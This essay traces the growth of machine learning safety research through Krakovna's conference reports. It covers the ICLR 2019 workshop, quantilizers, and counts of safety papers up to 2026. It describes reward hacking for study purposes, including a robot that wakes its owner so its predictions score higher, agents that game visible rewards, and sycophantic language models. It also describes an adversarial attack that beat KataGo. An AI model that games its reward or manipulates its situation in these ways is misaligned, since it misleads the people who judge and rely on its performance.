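Krakovna's last conference report is about Safe Machine Learning, a workshop she helped to organise at ICLR 2019. Around 100 people attended. The earlier reliability workshops had mixed near-term and long-term questions without much comment, but a main goal of this one was to bring together the researchers working on each.

The organisers divided the subject by what can go wrong, and not by how advanced the system is. The workshop's abstract, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, credits the division to Ortega and colleagues (2018):

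| Area | The task | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the system's purpose | Reward hacking, side effects, learning people's preferences, fairness |
| Robustness | Make the system withstand disturbance | Adapting to change, verification, worst cases, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Monitor and control what the system does | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

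The scheme puts fairness and reward hacking in the same row, though different researchers usually study them. This makes some sense, because a hiring program that learns from prejudiced decisions and a boat that circles a lagoon for points are both doing what someone specified and not what anyone should want. The NIPS papers fit the scheme too. The robot with no information about lava had a specification problem, the rover in the crater had a robustness problem, and the robot with the off switch had an assurance problem.

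Each area had one invited talk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on specification and explained value alignment in terms of inverse reinforcement learning. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of three of the 2016 and 2017 papers on adversarial examples, spoke on robustness. He argued for dynamic defences, which keep changing so that an attacker has no fixed target. He also urged researchers to look beyond small changes to existing images, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Cynthia Rudin spoke on assurance and argued that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. Lower accuracy had been one of the worries in the 2015 dispute.

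In shorter talks on accepted papers, Avraham Ruderman described searching for the situations where an agent performs worst, which turned up surprises such as agents that couldn't find the goal in a simple maze. Beomsu Kim suggested why adversarial training also makes it easier to see which parts of an image a network is responding to.

The workshop accepted 35 papers, and Krakovna counted 5 as long-term and 30 as near-term. The near-term papers were on:

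- adversarial examples (14);
- interpretability (5);
- safe reinforcement learning (3);
- other kinds of robustness (3);
- fairness (2);
- verification (2);
- privacy (1).

She explained that half of the near-term submissions had been about adversarial examples, so the accepted papers leaned the same way. The turnout was lopsided for a workshop meant to join two communities. The line between near-term and long-term work is also sometimes unclear. The near-term count includes three papers on safe reinforcement learning, while the long-term count includes a paper about agents avoiding catastrophes in new environments.

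### A robot that makes its own job easier

One of the long-term papers, by David Krueger and colleagues, is about systems that improve their results by changing the world they are tested on. In Krakovna's example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake her early in the morning, when the answer is easier to guess.

Suppose she wants coffee on 60 percent of mornings when she wakes by herself, and on 95 percent when something wakes her at five. A robot that always predicts coffee can raise its accuracy from 60 to 95 percent by waking her at five, without getting any better at predicting.

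Krueger and colleagues call this a self-induced distributional shift, because the system itself has changed the "distribution", or mix of situations, it has to deal with. A hidden incentive for distributional shift is one that the designer didn't intend and may not notice.

Whether the incentive has any effect depends on the training. If the robot learns only from how well each guess fitted that morning, it isn't rewarded for making the morning predictable. But the paper concerns meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns. If that process favours whatever produces the best results over many mornings, it will favour waking the owner, even though nobody included waking people in the reward. Krueger and colleagues produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

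The problem would be easy to miss because the usual warning sign is a bad score, and here the score goes up, so someone would have to notice that the owner is tired.

### Quantilization

Ryan Carey's paper tested quantilizers, an idea from Jessica Taylor of MIRI. They are designed to limit harm, even if they score lower as a result. If a reward function has a loophole, the action with the highest reward may well be the one that exploits it. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take in that situation. It ranks them by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

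With q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks at random from the best tenth of plans. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ordinary plans, one of which exploits a loophole and does 100 units of harm while the rest do none. Picking any plan at random causes 0.1 units of harm on average. An agent that maximises reward always picks the loophole and causes 100. The quantilizer picks from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1 percent chance of choosing the harmful one and causes 1 unit on average.

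That is ten times the ordinary level, and it can't be worse. Throwing away nine tenths of the plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before, and no plan gains more than that. In general:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary actions

The method is attractive because the limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. The designer chooses q, which determines how much performance to give up for that limit. At q = 1 the agent just imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser again and the limit becomes useless.

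The guarantee still depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause one in every 100,000 tries. The factor can also multiply across steps, so an agent that quantilizes each of two steps separately may be up to 100 times as likely as an ordinary person to take a particular harmful pair of steps.

Carey built versions of three standard test environments (Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball) in which the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. In all three, the quantilizer avoided gaming the visible reward and earned more true reward than either an imitation agent or an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. These are small environments with deliberate loopholes. On a real task, the designer would have to choose q without being able to check the true reward.

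Krakovna summarised three other papers on long-term safety. Vanessa Kosoy designed a learning algorithm that avoids traps by leaving some decisions to an outside adviser. Kenton and colleagues found that agents trained in only a few grid worlds avoided more catastrophes in new ones if they combined several models or used a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. Clark and Hadfield proposed requiring AI developers to choose a regulator from a private market that the government oversees.

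### What the panels thought would carry over

The workshop's two panels discussed research priorities and where areas of safety overlap. They wanted more realistic assumptions about attackers, more input from social scientists on definitions of fairness, and better cybersecurity. They also asked for richer tests of value alignment, such as having an agent build something new in the video game Minecraft without touching what is already there.

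The main conclusion about overlap was that progress on interpretability would help with every safety problem. That seems right for finding faults, since someone who can see what a network responds to is more likely to notice when it responds to the wrong thing. It is less convincing for deciding what the system should do, because a bank can understand its lending model perfectly and still disagree with its customers about what is fair.

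Robustness to adversarial examples might also help with value alignment. An agent that games its reward has, in a sense, found an adversarial example for the reward function, a situation that scores well but shouldn't. But the panel warned that similar problems don't always have the same solution, and that a method for today's systems may not be general enough for value alignment. The warning is worth taking seriously because the detectors from 2017 didn't work against even the next attack on the same pictures.

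## Do the reports show that safety research grew within machine learning?

Krakovna's reports give the impression that safety research was growing within machine learning. She described one evening symposium in 2015 and listed six long-term safety papers in 2016. In 2017 she reported talks in the main programme and a workshop on alignment, and by 2019 she was helping to run a workshop with 35 papers.

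David Abel (2017), who also attended NIPS 2017, had much the same impression. He wrote in *NeurIPS 2017* that safety research was starting to mix with the rest of machine learning, and he welcomed it. He added that machine learning researchers had cared about some of the same problems for a while, but for different reasons and in different terms. If so, part of the apparent growth is two groups noticing that they were working on the same problems.

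### The conferences were growing too

NIPS doubled in size between 2015 and 2017, so the number of safety papers could have doubled without safety becoming more prominent. The attendance figures for 2015 and 2016 below are Krakovna's, and the paper counts for 2015 come from the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Brief Review of NIPS 2015*. The other figures come from *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017), which records the statistics that the organisers presented at the opening session.

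| NIPS | Attendance | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | almost 4,000 | 1,838 | 403 |
| 2016 | almost 6,000 | 2,500 | about 540 (estimate) |
| 2017 | over 8,000 | 3,240 | 679 |

The estimate for 2016 assumes that NIPS accepted about the same proportion of submissions as in 2015 and 2017. The attendance for 2016 is also uncertain, since Abel's notes give 5,000 registrations.

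Two of the six safety papers Krakovna mentioned for 2016 were in the main programme, making up about 0.4 percent of it. Abel's notes on one 2017 reinforcement learning session include three safety talks, on inverse reward design, repeated inverse reinforcement learning and safe interruptibility. These were also about 0.4 percent of that year's 679 papers. Both years probably had safety papers that neither Krakovna nor Abel mentioned, and one more in 2017 would have raised that year's share by a third. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show no sign of rapid growth.

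The workshops also grew slowly. Krakovna counted five of the 35 papers at the 2019 workshop as long-term, compared with three of 29 at the 2016 reliability workshop. But ICLR had only just begun to hold workshops by topic, so a safety workshop there would not have been possible in 2017, regardless of interest.

### Her choice of subject

Krakovna also changed what she reported on. Her 2015 report covers the whole conference and her 2016 report covers safety, so a reader can't tell whether NIPS 2015 had fewer safety papers or she just didn't list them. She later focused on security and on a single workshop, which is reasonable for blog highlights but would be odd for a survey.

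Krakovna helped to organise the first and last events in the series, the 2015 symposium and the 2019 workshop. According to CSER, the 2016 workshop it co-sponsored encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety, so such events probably led to some of the papers she then reported. Several of the events also shared organisers. Steinhardt helped to organise all four of the reliability and alignment workshops in 2016 and 2017, and Hadfield-Menell three of them. A few active people can organise many events without views in the field having changed, but they didn't write all the papers themselves, and the conferences kept hosting the events.

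Researchers had reasons to work on near-term safety that did not depend on concern about long-term safety. Adversarial examples, the subject of 14 of the 35 papers in 2019, were a puzzle about how neural networks work and a practical problem for anyone selling an image classifier. Interest in fairness came partly from what governments wanted to do with machine learning. Abel wrote that Kate Crawford, in her 2017 keynote on bias, mentioned a request from the Trump administration for a system to screen people at the border by their inferred potential for crime. A researcher could be alarmed by that without having an opinion about superintelligence. Krakovna may therefore have been right that near-term safety had become mainstream, but this is weak evidence that long-term safety had too.

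### Other evidence from the time

People in the safety field wrote yearly reviews of its research, partly to advise donors. The reviewer of 2017's work noticed a large increase in interest in safety that year, which matches Krakovna's account, but found it hard to tell who deserved credit for it.

A review of alignment work in 2019 drew on roughly 500 articles, some from 2018, even though it mostly left out interpretability and adversarial examples. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts only nine safety papers in the main programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for 2019. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Most safety research was evidently appearing elsewhere, in workshops, on blogs and as papers that no conference had accepted. The safety field could therefore grow a good deal without growing much within machine learning.

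Existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, took even longer to appear in technical work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it at length. The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 believed that theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. They offered $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to that risk, which suggests that few researchers were already writing such explanations.

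In 2017 Krakovna judged that long-term safety was slowly going mainstream. That fits the reports if she meant the technical problems, because papers on learning a reward function from people were in the main programme by then. It fits less well if she meant the worry about advanced AI that led many safety researchers to work on those problems. Hadfield-Menell's remark about what could get through peer review in 2015 suggests that some of them deliberately kept that worry out of their papers.

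### Counts up to 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also shows when the growth happened. The analysis took all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 on and used a language model to sort them into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covered work on misalignment and on the most advanced models. Work on fairness and ethics went into a separate class, as did work on truthfulness, reliability and explainability.

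| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose slowly until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year. In his late 2023 talk *AGI Safety*, Gleave (2023) recalled a time when other researchers would dismiss anyone who brought up general AI. He thought this had changed in the previous year or two. GPT-4 had surprised many people in the field, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Most of the growth came well after Krakovna's last conference report, and chatbots probably contributed more to it than workshops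 did.

The early workshops may have prepared people to do this research once others became interested, but most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to the safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available did, or 16 percent. The 2026 figure is a minimum because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed some credits.

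Some of the growth may also reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. The classifier reads abstracts, and researchers have more reason to mention safety there now than they did in 2016. The early counts would miss researchers who left it out to please reviewers. This change can hardly explain all of a 25-fold increase, though, because much of the new research is about things that barely existed in 2019, such as safeguards for chatbots.

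Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers across all years. Training methods for alignment come next with 457, followed by adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) with 286. Krakovna's current subjects are still rare at these conferences, with 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control.

Growth is slower under wider definitions of safety. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences, which also includes fairness, privacy and transparency. These papers rose 29 percent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while the narrower count more than tripled.

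The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, looked beyond conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number roughly quadrupled. Safety articles made up only about 2 percent of AI research. Part of the increase reflects growth in AI research as a whole, which more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The safety counts come from a model that ETO trained to find articles on any topic commonly linked to AI safety or security, and the model makes some mistakes.

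ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety because there is no accepted standard, as its *How we define AI safety* points out. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the safety field criticised the inclusion of problems such as bias, while others praised it. People can quote the 2 percent figure to show that safety is neglected or the 25-fold increase to show that it's booming.

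Much of the broader growth also came from outside the groups Krakovna wrote about. According to ETO's *AI safety*, yearly output of safety articles rose by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024. Tsinghua University in Beijing produced 588 articles over that period, second to Carnegie Mellon's 646.

NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 papers, 13 times as many as in 2015, and had 63 workshops. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, planned to present ten papers there and help run a workshop (UK AISI, 2025). Informal safety meetings at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people each, according to their organisers on the ICLR site. About 100 people came to Krakovna's workshop in 2019. Safety has grown much less by attendance than by number of papers, though an evening social and a day of talks may attract different people.

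### Does one kind of safety work crowd out another?

In her 2018 essay, Krakovna argued that more research on long-term safety does not come at the expense of work on present systems, and described the funding for the two as "two growing pies" with little overlap. She noted that FLI's first grant programme had paid for some work on current problems, such as the economic and legal effects of AI. She also thought the two kinds of work attract different people, since someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to work on algorithmic bias than on superintelligence.

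The count to 2026 gives some support to Krakovna's point about funding. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy, one of the donors she named, in 120 safety papers, and the next largest charitable funder in only ten. But most safety papers were not funded by such donors, and their funding may well come from sources that also pay for other AI research.

Her argument about talent holds up less well now, because it relied on the long-term field being very small, and a field with 999 papers at two conferences is no longer very small. Without that field, most of these researchers would presumably have worked on something else, though not necessarily fairness, since far more people in machine learning work on making models more capable.

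Krakovna called people who care about present systems and people who care about future ones "natural allies", though they haven't always behaved that way. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways of dealing with the tension between AI safety and AI ethics: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". After analysing 3,550 papers, they favour bridging, with a focus on problems that connect the two fields. Krakovna had similarly asked for more work on interpretability and adversarial examples.

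### The paradigmatic gap

A more basic doubt is whether research on today's systems will help with much more capable ones. Nearly all the work in Krakovna's reports takes what she calls the machine learning approach, in which researchers pick a problem they expect in advanced AI and study it in current systems. The foundations approach, which MIRI has taken, starts from superintelligent AI and tries to work out the theory from first principles. It accounts for hardly any of the growth at conferences, with 27 of 2,328 papers on the foundations of agency. The rising share would do little to reassure someone who thinks that only the foundations approach can work.

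By 2018 the machine learning approach faced an objection known as the paradigmatic gap, which is illustrated by an analogy with horses. In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand horses, and their manure and carcasses were filling the city. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Then cars replaced horses, ending that problem but creating exhaust fumes, which the planner could not have foreseen. Collisions remained a danger, but cars called for protections such as airbags, which looked nothing like the measures used against runaway horses.

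Safety research could go wrong in the same two ways. Researchers may be studying a problem that will disappear with the current technology, or the problem may be right but their solution may work only on current systems. The objection depends on how much the technology will change before advanced AI arrives, not on how many years that will take.

Krakovna and Jan Leike answered the objection in a discussion they ran at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018. They said that someone in the age of carriages could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which would all be useful for cars. Leike suggested imagining extremely fast horses. This might have led a planner to propose roads without pedestrians, but also to worry needlessly about what high speed does to the human body. Krakovna thought preparing early was worth a few false alarms.

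This reply identifies what matters, though hindsight makes it look easier than it was, because everyone now knows which precautions proved useful. A seat belt works in both a carriage and a car because a sudden stop is dangerous whatever was pulling the vehicle. The machine learning approach similarly needs problems that come from giving a system an objective, not from the particular way it learns.

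Krakovna and Leike then went through a list of assumptions that might fail. They rated each from 1 to 10 on how much safety work relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They stressed that these were quick judgments, and in words they came to roughly this:

| Assumption | Does safety work rely on it? | Will it hold for general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts and receives some kind of reward | Strongly | Almost certainly |
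| It chooses from a list of separate actions | Strongly | Doubtful |
| It is separate from its environment | A lot | Moderately likely |
| Training ends before use begins | Useful for early tests | Methods should be easy to extend if it fails |

They added that much of the work on designing good objectives doesn't depend on how the system learns. An audience member gave another reason for confidence, arguing that if there are many ways to build general AI, the ones with the most money and effort behind them are most likely to succeed first.

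The ratings look fairly good now. The leading systems are language models, which companies train first to predict text and then partly by reinforcement learning. In 2023, Gleave expected developers to rely more on learning by trial and error as they ran out of text. Praas, Balland and colleagues found in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the conference's largest and fastest-growing field. Even the assumption that Krakovna and Leike doubted still holds in a way, since a language model picks each piece of text from a fixed list. But the pieces can add up to almost any plan or computer program, so the list does little to limit what the system can do.

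But the ratings did not reflect the importance of learning from text. Alice's robot drove into lava because nobody had told it about lava, while a language model has been trained on text about lava before anyone gives it a goal. Designers today don't need to describe as much of the world in a reward function, but they need to do more to ensure that the model acts on what it has learned.

The problem of reward hacking has remained more relevant than most of the solutions in Krakovna's reports. Gleave described language models that praise an argument if the user likes it and criticise it if the user doesn't. Training on people's judgments can make this worse, because people reward answers that please them. In 2018 Krakovna and Leike had noted a related weakness of learning from people: it's hard to tell when a system has received the right amount and kind of human data.

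Much more capable systems have also remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Gleave's colleagues studied KataGo, a Go program that beats DeepMind's AlphaZero about 98 percent of the time, which itself almost never lost to the original AlphaGo. They trained an opponent that found a simple way to surround KataGo's stones without it reacting. The opponent won 72 percent of its games even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it ever would against a person. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the method and beat KataGo himself.
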